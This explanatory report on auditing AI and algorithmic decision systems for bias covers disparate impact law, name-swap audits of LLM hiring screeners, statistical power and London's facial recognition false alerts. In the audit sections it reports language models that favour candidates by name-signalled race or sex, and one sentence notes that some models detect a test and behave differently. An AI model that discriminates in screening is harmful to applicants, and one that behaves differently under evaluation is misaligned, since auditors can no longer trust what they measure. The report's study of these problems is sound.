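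The commissioners also argued that the FTC under their predecessors had wrongly treated the gap between groups' average prices as the unfair practice itself in two earlier dealership cases, without identifying an objectionable policy that caused it. A dealer can defend a pricing policy by pointing to its benefits, but it is hard to say what benefit a gap has. The same objection would apply to an AI audit that reported a disparity without examining the rule or the data behind it.

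The EEOC has continued to withdraw its guidance. In July it proposed to end the annual reports in which employers count their workers by race and sex (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

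The EEOC had not finished rescinding the Uniform Guidelines by the autumn. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes a plan to issue a final rule in November, effective in January 2027, and a separate proposal to end the Guidelines' recordkeeping requirements. By October the White House was reviewing the rescission, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* also reports. No final rule had been reported by early December, so the EEOC's version of the Guidelines appears to remain in force.

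### What still binds employers

The Justice Department told businesses that they could use aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores, and that different results for different groups would not by themselves violate Title VII. Employment lawyers have been more cautious. *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Husch Blackwell, points out that the Office of Legal Counsel cannot amend Title VII or overrule the Supreme Court. Rejected applicants can still sue, and state and local agencies can enforce their own laws, some of which are stricter. The firm advises employers to keep checking that their hiring practices are job-related.

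Rescinding the Guidelines could even leave some employers more exposed to liability. The National Law Review explains that the Guidelines gave them an accepted way to prove business necessity. Without the Guidelines, an employer would still have to prove it, but would be less certain what a court would accept. Because courts might still find the old validation principles persuasive, the article suggests that companies keep their validation records and continue to analyze their workforce data under attorney-client privilege. Many companies might then continue to calculate outcome statistics that the public would never see.

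The law on lending is less settled. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said in 2024 that every court to face the question had accepted disparate impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (quoted in American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The current commissioners answer that none of those courts had dealt with the Supreme Court's test for reading discrimination statutes, set out in *Inclusive Communities*.

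A group of former EEOC leaders, including Burrows and Yang, published a rebuttal of the Justice Department's opinion on July 1. As Husch Blackwell summarizes it, they argue that since 1964 Title VII has prohibited both intentional discrimination and practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities. They object that the Office of Legal Counsel relies on Justice Antonin Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci* and neglects how the majority reconciled the two kinds of claim. They also think the opinion would give employers broad latitude to use AI screening tools that nobody has validated against the job's requirements.

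On quotas, the former officials say that the Office offers no evidence that disparate impact law pressures employers into decisions based on race. *Ricci* is some evidence, since the city discarded its exam results because of race. But it is only one case, and the city lost, so employers have had a legal reason since 2009 not to do the same. The Office sees the same facts as proof that fear of liability distorts decisions even when the employer would have won. In the interview study by Black and colleagues, some lenders kept models that produced a disparity and wrote memos to defend them, which suggests that liability does not always force companies to balance their numbers, at least in lending. The study cannot rule out the quiet balancing that O'Connor predicted, because companies would have good reason to hide it from interviewers.

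### Liability and evidence

The quota objection is about whether a gap should create liability, not whether it is evidence of a problem. A screener's pass rates would be just as informative in a country with no discrimination law. The constitutional argument is also about liability, as is the FTC's complaint that disparate impact claims brand people as racists without proof of motive. Someone could accept all three objections and still use outcome statistics to decide which AI systems to inspect.

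Innocent causes and biased rules can produce the same totals, so a raw gap is not enough to tell which is responsible. The argument about innocent causes doesn't show that they are the usual explanation. Investigators can test some innocent explanations, for example by comparing only qualified people, as O'Connor's complaint about unqualified people in the comparison pool suggests. If the screener from the electrician example passes licensed women less often than licensed men, unequal licensing cannot explain that difference.

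The FTC's criticisms of statistical methods vary in strength. Estimating people's race from surnames and addresses does introduce errors. But the commissioners also list the four-fifths rule and Fisher's exact test among "suspect methodologies." Fisher's test is a textbook way to calculate how likely chance is to produce a gap in a small table. The commissioners cite court cases against these methods without explaining what is statistically wrong with them.

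The standard for business necessity affects what evidence gets produced as well as who is liable. If an employer can defeat a claim by showing a plausible connection to the job, it has less reason to pay for a validation study. Without such studies, it is harder to find out whether a particular gap has one of the innocent causes that critics describe.

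## The case for testing individual decisions

If investigators cannot tell from totals whether a gap comes from a biased rule or an innocent cause, they can test the software itself. In a counterfactual audit, they change one feature of an input, such as a name, and check whether the decision changes.

One job applicant ran a small version of this test. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a woman over 55 applied to iTutorGroup, which hired English tutors for students in China, and its software automatically rejected her. HR Dive reports that she reapplied about a day later with a more recent date of birth and otherwise identical information, and the company offered her an interview. The EEOC sued, alleging that the software had rejected more than 200 people because of their age. The company denied the allegations and settled for $365,000.

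If the woman had known only that iTutorGroup hired few older tutors, she could not have shown that it denied her an interview because of her age. Aggregate statistics don't give rejected applicants the evidence to contest their own rejections, or show an employer that wants to correct its mistakes which decisions to reconsider.

Researchers have long tested employers by sending them matched applications under different names. But a recruiter may notice the same résumé arriving twice, or may be in a different mood the second time. An auditor with access to a screening program can run both versions through it thousands of times under the same conditions.

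### How a counterfactual audit works

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) audited 14 large language models. They created four candidate profiles for each of about 6,000 real US job postings. They made two copies of every profile, with the same education, work history, age and gender, and gave one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Each model read each copy separately and decided whether the candidate should get a phone interview, which produced 24,024 pairs of yes-or-no decisions per model.

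A pair that gets the same answer twice carries no information about a gap, so the evidence comes from the pairs that split. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, 953 pairs favored the white name and 443 favored the Black name. The difference of 510, divided by 24,024, is a gap of 2.1 percentage points. If names made no difference, the splits should favor each side about equally often. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from that:

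χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b and c are the two counts of split pairs, so the result is 509² ÷ 1,396, or about 186. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time.

Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. An audit of one model is therefore poor evidence about its successor.

### Why the applicant pool stops mattering

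If a screener passes one copy of a résumé and rejects another that differs only in the name, differences in qualifications between groups of applicants cannot explain the result. Suppose two firms each screen 1,000 men and 1,000 women for work as electricians. At Firm A, fewer women than men have a license, and the screener passes everyone who has one. At Firm B, equal numbers of men and women have a license, but the screener rejects a third of the licensed women because of their names.

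| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed men | 600 | 600 |
| Licensed women | 400 | 600 |
| Men passed | 600 | 600 |
| Women passed | 400 | 400 |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Women who would pass under a man's name | 0 | 200 |

The two firms have identical selection rates, but a name swap can tell them apart. Because only the name changes, the test also provides evidence of causation, which courts require in disparate impact cases.

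### Auditing decisions one at a time

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes running this kind of test on every decision an applicant tracking system makes. The auditor first separates the system's inputs into two groups, with legitimate qualifications in one and protected traits and their close proxies in the other. For each applicant, the auditor changes the traits and proxies to the values of an advantaged group, leaves the qualifications alone and scores the application again. If the new score falls on the other side of the cutoff, the audit flags the decision.

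Barach had no access to a commercial system, so Barach trained a stand-in on US census records. The model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and Barach treated a yes as passing the screen. The model could use sex, race and whether someone was over 40. On 14,653 test records, it passed women at 8% of the rate for men.

Resetting the protected inputs changed 8.0% of the decisions. In 0.9% of all decisions, a rejection became an acceptance, and the other changes were from acceptance to rejection. One rejected person's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3, enough to pass.

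Because reviewers cannot reread every application, Barach ranked the decisions by how much rescoring changed the score. The top 5% contained 55% of the people whose rejections the reset would reverse, while choosing cases by group membership found only 6% of them. This overstates the ranking's usefulness, because the same rescoring also determined which rejections would be reversed, and an auditor who can rescore every application could list those reversals without a ranking.

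When Barach changed every flagged decision to its counterfactual result, the impact ratio for women rose from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below 0.80. Education and weekly working hours, which the audit had treated as legitimate qualifications, were correlated with the protected traits.

### How large a gap counts

Even when candidates are equally qualified, someone must decide how large a gap in outcomes amounts to misbehavior. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which language models ranked equally qualified candidates whose names signaled different races and sexes. For the model GritLM, the paper took the top 50 candidates in each hiring scenario and divided the lower of the selection rates for Black and white men by the higher.

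The average ratio was 0.763, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.759 to 0.768, so more data of the same kind would hardly change it. Individual scenarios ranged from 0.04 to 1. With a threshold of 0.80, 55% of the scenarios counted as discriminatory. The researchers then tried a threshold of 0.666, which corresponds to choosing 20 candidates from one group and 30 from the other. They calculated that this was the smallest statistically significant gap. With that threshold, only 21% of the scenarios counted as discriminatory, even though the model's decisions were the same.

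Wilson and colleagues also examined 28 sets of results in published studies of hiring tools and found that 21 gave a single figure with no indication of its uncertainty. Readers of these studies cannot tell whether the conclusions depend on a narrow choice like this one.

### Changes that favor no group

Some systems treat people arbitrarily without disadvantaging any group. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had language models summarize each résumé under eight names that signaled different combinations of race and sex. Another model then scored the candidate's fit for the job from 1 to 10. When GPT-4o-mini judged candidates only by the sentence that evaluated them, no group scored significantly higher than another, so an audit of group averages would have found nothing wrong. Yet in 57% of cases the eight versions did not all receive the same score, and in 14%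 the scores differed by at least two points.

But the names did not cause all of this variation, because language models can give different answers to identical requests. Nghiem and colleagues also ran each résumé twice under the same name. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name sharply altered the tone of the evaluation, repeating the request with the same name did too. Without that second run, an auditor may mistake random variation for bias.

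### A rule that passes every name swap

Suppose a screener rejects anyone with a gap of more than a year in their employment history. If an auditor changes an applicant's name from Emily to Ryan, the gap remains and the screener still rejects the application, so the test will show no difference however many times the auditor repeats it.

The screener will probably also reject more women. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) notes that women's earnings fall after motherhood partly because some mothers cut their hours or leave full-time work. If 10% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants have a long gap, and the screener passes everyone else, the selection rates are 90% for men and 70% for women. The impact ratio is 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule.

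Duke Power's diploma requirement would also have passed a name-swap test. Name swaps are better suited to finding unequal treatment of otherwise identical people.

An auditor who suspected the career-gap rule could remove the gap from a résumé and see whether the decision changed. A change would confirm that the rule exists, but showing that it excludes more women would still require data on the applicants. Whether the rule is justified depends partly on whether people with employment gaps perform as well as others once hired, and *BiasLab* (2026) reports finding no published study that directly establishes this.

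In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) give evidence of both kinds of blind spot in language models. They built about 60,000 synthetic résumés in which sex, race, age, education and experience were related much as they are in the US population. They then estimated how much of each model's scoring gap came from education and experience, how much from names and addresses, and how much from neither. In 6 of 120 tests, the gap came only from education and experience, so swapping names should not have revealed it. In 6 others, opposing effects canceled out and left an overall gap close to zero, so the effects would not have shown up in totals.

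### Imperfect names and artificial résumés

A name is also an ambiguous signal. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., 2026) points out that names convey education, income and citizenship as well as race, so a model that reacts to a name might be reacting to any of these. The researchers added pronouns, memberships and descriptive phrases to 2,484 résumés to make the signal clearer, but the models still often missed it. When asked to identify the group, four models labeled the white versions as intended only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. If a model does not detect a difference, the absence of a gap is weak evidence of how it would treat people whose background is obvious.

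Adding more cues also makes it harder to tell which one changed the result. Keita and colleagues found that all five models they tested estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, by about 1% to 3%. But the male versions also used words such as "decisive," while the female versions used words such as "empathetic." When the wording was otherwise identical, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert.

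Test résumés may also differ from what a deployed system receives. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic context. Interview rates then favored Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points. Some models can also detect a test and behave differently.

Auditors increasingly use language models to write test résumés. This makes testing cheaper, but the models may accidentally make one version of a résumé sound more qualified than another. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, try to prevent this by writing a neutral résumé first and adding the demographic signals in a separate step. They tested 100 base candidates using nine measures of fairness and ranking quality. Two measures gave borderline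 results that the others missed. One of those results concerned the neutral résumés, so a warning from such a system does not necessarily indicate bias.

### Tests available before deployment

Raghavan and Kim propose that auditors keep comparing selection rates and add three measures while a model is still in development. At that stage, the developer has records of past employees' outcomes, such as whether each stayed for two years. After deployment, nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have performed.

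The proposed measures are:

- **Predictive validity:** how accurately the model predicts the outcome.
- **Differential validity:** whether it predicts less accurately for some groups than for others.
- **Subgroup calibration:** whether people from different groups who receive the same score turn out equally well.

Comparing selection rates cannot replace these measures. A model that chooses at random selects every group at about the same rate, but it is useless for finding good employees. A more sophisticated model could select men and women equally often but predict women's performance much less accurately, and so pass over the strongest women.

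The extra measures are reliable only if the records behind them are. If managers have systematically underrated women, a model that repeats their judgments will look accurate. Raghavan and Kim would keep selection rates partly because they do not depend on those judgments. The records may also come from an unrepresentative group of people, and a model that selects groups at equal rates in New York may not do so in Atlanta. Raghavan and Kim would therefore not let a firm use a passed audit as a defense against later claims. Allowing that defense would also encourage deployers to choose whichever model passes.

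### Which method catches what

| Misbehavior | Selection rates | Name swaps | Validity tests before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring the same résumé lower under a woman's name | Sometimes, but differences among applicants can imitate or hide it | Yes, if the model picks up the signal | Sometimes, if women outperform men with the same score |
| Applying a neutral rule that excludes more women | Yes, with enough applicants | No | Can show whether the rule predicts performance |
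| Changing decisions arbitrarily with the name | No, if no group loses overall | Yes, when compared with repeated identical requests | Not directly |
| Predicting less accurately for one group | No | No | Yes, if the records are sound |

A positive result also means something different for each method. If testing individual decisions shows that a screener reliably rejects a résumé under one name and accepts it under another, the employer can hardly defend the difference as job-related. A disparity in aggregate statistics may come from a career-gap rule that excludes more women, which the employer may still be able to justify.

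## How many decisions a test needs

A test based on outcomes can use only the decisions a system has actually made, whereas an auditor who swaps names on applications can repeat the test thousands of times. Whether there are enough decisions depends on the size of the gap the auditor wants to detect, and statisticians can calculate the number needed before they see any data.

### Calculating power

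The firm in the worked table had no statistically significant gap. Suppose its procedure really does favor men, so that in the long run it would hire 30% of men and 20% of women. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting this, a common target for power, needs n people of each sex:

n = [ 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two hiring rates and p is their average, 25%. The 1.96 is the cutoff for significance at 5%, and the 0.84 comes from the target of 80%. The top of the fraction is about 2.93 and the bottom is 0.01, so the auditor needs about 293 men and 293 women.

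| People in each group | Chance of detecting 30% against 20% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6% |
| 50 | 21% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 293 | 80% |
| 500 | 96% |

With 100 people of each sex, the firm would probably have passed the significance test even though the gap was real. An employer with ten of each learns almost nothing, because one changed decision each way can reverse the result, as in Raghavan and Kim's smaller example.

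Smaller gaps need far more data because the sample size formula divides by the square of the gap. Detecting a difference between rates of 30% and 25% takes about 1,250 people per group, while detecting one between 30% and 27% takes about 3,550. When one group is much smaller than the other, the test is less precise than the total sample size suggests. A pool of 950 men and 50 women gives roughly the same precision as 95 of each, so a company with 1,000 engineering applicants with this split may be unable to detect a ten-point gap.

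### False alarms and misses

The four-fifths rule has no cutoff for chance, so it can flag a firm that treats men and women identically. If such a firm hires 25% of each in the long run, luck alone would push the impact ratio below 0.80 for one sex or the other in more than a third of batches of 100 men and 100 women.

| Test, with 100 people in each group | Flags fair hiring (25% for both) | Misses a real gap (30% against 20%) |
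|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule | About 36% | About 23% |
| Significance test at 5% | About 5% | About 63% |

Industrial psychologists have found the same pattern in simulations that draw many batches of applicants from a population whose true hiring rates are known. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, found that the four-fifths rule often indicated adverse impact where the population had none. Requiring statistical significance as well reduced these false alarms, but the combined test misses more real gaps.

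Collins and Morris (2008) compared several significance tests in *Testing for Adverse Impact When Sample Size Is Small*. All of the tests had so little power in small samples that Collins and Morris considered them of limited value, though the ordinary z-test did reasonably well except in the smallest samples. The FTC distrusts Fisher's exact test, and Collins and Morris also advised against it, but because it is too cautious and misses real gaps, an error that favors employers.

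So "no significant gap" can mean that the system is fair or that the sample was too small to detect a gap. A reader can tell which only if the auditor reports the test's power or a confidence interval, which shows the range of gaps consistent with the data. For the firm in the worked table, the 95% interval runs from about 2 percentage points in women's favor to 22 in men's. The data are compatible both with no discrimination and with men being hired at more than twice the rate of women.

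### Gaps too small to matter

Large deployers can make so many decisions that almost any difference is statistically significant. The screening tool with 10,000 applicants of each sex showed a significant difference even though it satisfied the four-fifths rule. Lawyers and statisticians therefore also consider practical significance, meaning whether a gap is large enough to matter.

Different measures of the size of a disparity can conflict. The tool's impact ratio of 0.90 sounds minor, but 500 more women would have passed if the tool had passed them at the men's rate.

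The conflict was sharper in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014). Boston's police department tested officers' hair for drugs, and over eight years about 1.3% of Black officers and cadets tested positive for cocaine, compared with just under 0.3% of white ones. The impact ratio for passing the test was about 0.99, but the Black failure rate was more than four times the white rate. The city argued that the difference in pass rates was too small to have practical significance. The federal appeals court held that the plaintiffs did not need to show practical significance, partly because nobody could define it precisely enough to apply it. The court sent the case back for the lower court to consider whether the test was job-related.

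The court's approach makes sense for deciding who must explain a gap, since the employer can still justify it. It is less useful to an auditor choosing which of 50 models to investigate first. The number of people affected and the harm to each are better guides for that choice than z, which mostly reflects how much data the deployer has.

### Ten false alerts in London

London's Metropolitan Police uses a live facial recognition system that makes millions of decisions and very few errors. Cameras scan people in the street, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. When the similarity score passes a threshold, the software alerts officers, who compare the two images and decide what to do. An alert is false if it matches a passer-by to someone else.

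From September 11, 2024 to September 10, 2025, the Met's facial recognition cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces and produced 2,077 alerts. Ten alerts were false, eight of them for Black people. The Met's annual report called this "a very small sample size" and said that any demographic imbalances were "not statistically significant," according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, found it "disturbing" that 80% of the people wrongly flagged were Black.

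Ten is indeed a small number, but whether eight out of ten is surprising depends on how many of the people scanned were Black. If that share is p, and each false alert is equally likely to fall on anyone who walks past, the chance of eight or more is

45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

| Share of people scanned who were Black | Chance that 8 or more of 10 false alerts would be of Black people |
|---|---|
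| 13.5%, the share of London's population | About 4 in a million |
| 30% | 0.2% |
| 40% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% |

As in *Hazelwood*, the comparison group determines whether these ten alerts look damning or unremarkable. A two-sided test would find the result significant at the 5% level unless at least 44% of the people scanned were Black.

Nobody appears to have measured that share. The software immediately deletes the biometric data of people it does not match (Holgate and Farbey, 2026, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*), so the Met cannot recover it afterwards. The force's public log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (Metropolitan Police, 2026), estimates how many faces the cameras saw at each deployment but gives no ethnic breakdown. According to the South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*, the annual report attributes demographic imbalances in watchlist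 alerts to the placing of cameras in crime hotspots, which often overlap with deprived areas.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, Garbett (2026) counted 145 deployments in 2025 in wards where the share of White residents was below the London average and 86 in wards where it was above. Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly, wants the Met to stop using the technology.

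But location could explain the 44% share only if some of the deployment wards had very large Black populations. The South East Londoner reports that almost half of the 2025 deployments were in wards with an above-average Black population, so the rest were in wards where Black residents made up at most about 13.5%. For the overall share to reach 44%, the wards in the first group would have to average around 75%. The London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) names three deployment areas with especially large Black populations, and their shares are 34%, 36% and 40%.

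This is only a rough bound, because people on a shopping street do not all live nearby and some deployments scan ten times as many faces as others. Still, it makes the Met's claim that the result is "not statistically significant" hard to defend if the comparison is with the people who walked past. The ten alerts are fairly good evidence of a disparity, but they leave its size very uncertain, since the 95% interval for the Black share of false alerts runs from 44% to 97%.

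They are weaker evidence about the cause. If Black people are overrepresented on the watchlist, a Black passer-by has more possible lookalikes on it, so even software that is equally accurate for everyone could produce more false alerts for Black people.

The two sides also disagree about practical significance. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* emphasizes that 0.0003% of faces scanned led to false alerts. It adds that officers did not stop four of the ten people, spoke to the other six for under five minutes, and arrested none of them. A false alert can have more serious consequences. In February 2024, before the period the annual report covers, the system matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to his brother. Officers doubted the match but still made him prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give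 fingerprints.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in court and lost in April 2026. The judges, Holgate and Farbey, considered whether the policy left officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras, and did not settle the statistical question. They stressed that the merits of the technology were not the court's concern. According to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*, they described the risk of racial discrimination as "no more than faintly asserted."

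### Seven false matches

The Met also relies on a controlled test. In 2022 the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, sent volunteers past the cameras about 4,000 times during real deployments. It compared their faces with about 178,000 images, far more than a normal watchlist contains, to generate enough errors to study. At thresholds of 0.56 and 0.58, significantly more Black volunteers than white or Asian ones had false matches. At 0.60 and above there was no significant difference, and at 0.64 there were no false matches.

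After the April ruling, the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* cited this test as evidence that the system is "balanced with regard to ethnicity and gender" at the thresholds it uses, usually 0.64. Pete Fussey, a sociologist who has advised the UK government on facial recognition, disagrees. According to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*, he told reporters that the Met's conclusions rested on "just seven false matches," too weak a basis for universal claims.

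Fussey is right that a null result from seven errors proves little, as a later test on the same recordings shows. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) examined a different company's software, whose thresholds use a different scale. The table gives the share of passes that produced a false alert against a watchlist of about 180,000.

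| Threshold | False alerts | Volunteers affected | Black volunteers | White volunteers | Ethnic gap significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 48 | 27 | 3.52% | 0.12% | Yes |
| 50 | 21 | 10 | 1.71% | 0.00% | Yes |
| 55 | 7 | 3 | 0.54% | 0.00% | No |
| 63 | 0 | 0 | 0.00% | 0.00% | No errors to compare |

This software also produced seven false alerts at a threshold of 55. The laboratory acknowledges that seven is too few to reveal a demographic difference, yet it classifies the software as equitable at that threshold because the difference is not statistically significant. A more plausible reading is that raising the threshold reduces errors for everyone and leaves too few to show whether some groups are affected more than others. A deployer that makes its system more accurate benefits the public, but also makes any remaining bias harder to detect.

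The laboratory also considered practical significance. It accepted a statistically significant gap if even the worst-affected group had a false alert rate below 1 in 1,000 (0.1%), a limit taken from national police guidance. At a threshold of 50, the worst-affected group was Black women. The software failed with a watchlist of 18,000 images, where their expected rate was 0.267%, but passed with 1,800 images, where it was 0.027%. The Met's watchlists in 2026 mostly held between 17,000 and 19,000 images.

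### When nothing has gone wrong yet

A record with no failures is stronger evidence of a low failure rate when it covers more cases. If a system fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n cases with no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

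Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Sussex Police called its facial recognition "100 percent" accurate after three months in which none of its 61 alerts was false. Under the rule of three, the long-run share of false alerts could still be as high as 3/61, or about 5%. In the Met's annual figures, ten of 2,077 alerts were false, or 0.5%. A system with that error rate would produce 61 correct alerts in a row about three-quarters of the time, so the Sussex record gives little reason to think its system is better than the Met's.

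The cases must also be independent. Repeated passes by the same person are not, because a face that resembles someone on the watchlist will tend to cause the same error again. In the Corsight test, three people accounted for all seven false alerts at a threshold of 55. At the Met's usual threshold, the oversized watchlist produced no false matches in about 4,000 passes, but these came from only 401 volunteers, most of whom walked past ten times. If the passes were independent, the upper bound on the false match rate would be 1 in 1,300. Counting each volunteer once raises it to about 1 in 130. The bound is higher still for Black people, because only 111 of the volunteers were Black.

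Self-driving cars show how much data very rare failures require. There are about 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles on US roads. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need them to drive 250 million miles (3 ÷ 0.000000012) without a death. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organization RAND, makes the same calculation with a slightly lower death rate and gets 275 million miles.

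Waymo, which runs the largest US fleet of cars without human drivers, had reported 127 million driverless miles by September 2025, up from 96 million three months earlier. Even a record of no deaths over that distance would only put an upper limit of about 2.4 per 100 million miles on the death rate, which is twice the human rate. At the same pace, the fleet would have passed 250 million miles around September 2026, when a record of no deaths would lower that limit to about the human rate.

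On the broadest count, the record includes one fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. If that crash counts, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the company needs about 390 million miles. Safety researchers have to decide whether to count such a crash before they can calculate anything, and human drivers' totals include people who were hit while standing still.

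Whether the cars match the human rate is also the easiest question to answer. Estimating their death rate to within 20% is harder, because it takes about 96 deaths, or 8 billion miles at the human rate. By then the company would have replaced its software many times, so the early miles would no longer reflect how the cars drive. Researchers therefore also study injuries and airbag deployments, which are common enough to compare much sooner. These comparisons are evidence about deaths only if the same driving faults cause deaths and the more common outcomes.

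### Looking every month

Deployers usually test a system more than once. Suppose a company checks its résumé screener every month, using that month's applicants and a 5% significance cutoff, and the screener is fair. Each check has a 95% chance of finding nothing. All 12 checks find nothing with probability 0.95¹², or 54%, so the company has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm during the year. If each check instead used all the data collected so far, the checks would overlap and the chance would be about 20%, still four times the 5% rate for a single check.

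Testing many groups at once causes the same problem. The National Physical Laboratory tested for differences by sex, ethnicity, age, and the combination of sex and ethnicity. It warned that multiple tests raise the chance of a false alarm, but did not correct for this.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the tests. With 12 monthly checks, each would use a cutoff of about 0.4%, or a z of 2.87 instead of 1.96. That keeps the yearly risk of a false alarm below 5%, but detecting a difference between 30% and 20% in any one month would take about 514 people per group instead of 293.

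Sequential monitoring is more efficient because it carries evidence forward from one check to the next. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) describes its two parts, a chart statistic and a control limit. The chart statistic summarizes the evidence so far that the system has departed from its expected behavior, and the monitor raises an alarm when the statistic first exceeds the control limit. The designer sets the limit so that the chance of any false alarm over the whole period, rather than at each check, stays at a chosen level.

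One common version, the CUSUM chart, tracks a running total of how far errors exceed the expected number, resetting it to zero whenever it would become negative. A small excess that lasts for months eventually pushes the total over the limit, even if no single month looks unusual.

Another version works like a series of fair bets. Suppose that before any alerts arrive, an auditor in London assumes that half the people scanned are Black and wants to know whether the Black share of false alerts is closer to 80%. The auditor starts with a score of 1. Each false alert of a Black person multiplies the score by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each other false alert multiplies it by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. If the true share is 50%, the average multiplier is 1, as in a fair bet. A gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. So the auditor can check the score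 after every alert, indefinitely, and raise an alarm at 20 with no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm.

After eight alerts of Black people and two of others, the score would be about 6.9. If the four-to-one pattern continued, the score would pass 20 within six more alerts. If the auditor had assumed that 40% of the people scanned were Black, the score after the first ten alerts would be about 28. This example makes the evidence look stronger than it should, because the 80% comes from the same data used in the test. A real auditor would have to choose that figure in advance.

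Deployers also have to choose what to track. Feng and colleagues use the example of software that predicts which hospital patients will be readmitted. They point out that average accuracy is easy to interpret but can hide a decline in one subgroup. Tracking each subgroup is more sensitive, but it brings back the problem of multiple tests. Few deployers seem to be making these choices yet. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. The paper describes current checks as often manual and sporadic.

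### What would settle the London dispute

If the true Black share of false alerts is 80%, a test with about 20 false alerts would have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 50%. The Met probably has that many already. Its 2026 log lists 17 confirmed false alerts up to October 16, which brings the total to 27 with the earlier ten. The log doesn't include the ethnicity of the people involved, but the Met was able to report it for the earlier ten. If the true share were 65%, the test would need about 85 false alerts, which would take around four years to collect at the 2026 pace.

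The Met would also need to estimate the ethnic makeup of the crowds that pass its cameras. A random sample of about 385 passers-by is enough to estimate the Black share of a crowd to within five percentage points. Because crowds differ so much between Croydon and Oxford Circus, observers would have to sample many deployments and weight each sample by the number of faces scanned. They would sometimes misjudge people's ethnicity, but those errors would have to be very large to turn 20% into 44%.

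These two figures could show whether Black Londoners face more false alerts than other passers-by. To find out whether the software or the watchlist causes any difference, the Met would have to rerun recordings against a watchlist with equal numbers of people from each group. The National Physical Laboratory did this with the Corsight software, using about 30,000 images for each combination of sex and ethnicity. The gap at the lower thresholds still appeared, so an unbalanced watchlist cannot have caused it.

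## How base rates change what a gap means

Collecting data on more decisions makes the size of a gap more certain, but it cannot show whether the decision-maker is at fault. Whether a gap reflects a fault depends partly on the base rate, which is how common a trait is in a population before any decision. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 40% of the men and 28% of the women are qualified. A perfect screener, which passes every qualified applicant and nobody else, would have an impact ratio of 0.28 ÷ 0.40, or 0.70. With these base rates, it would fail the four-fifths rule no matter how many people applied.

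| Screener | Men passed | Women passed | Impact ratio | Qualified men rejected | Qualified women rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 400 | 280 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Biased against men | 280 | 280 | 1.00 | 120 | 0 |
| Careless with everyone | 400 | 340 | 0.85 | 120 | 84 |

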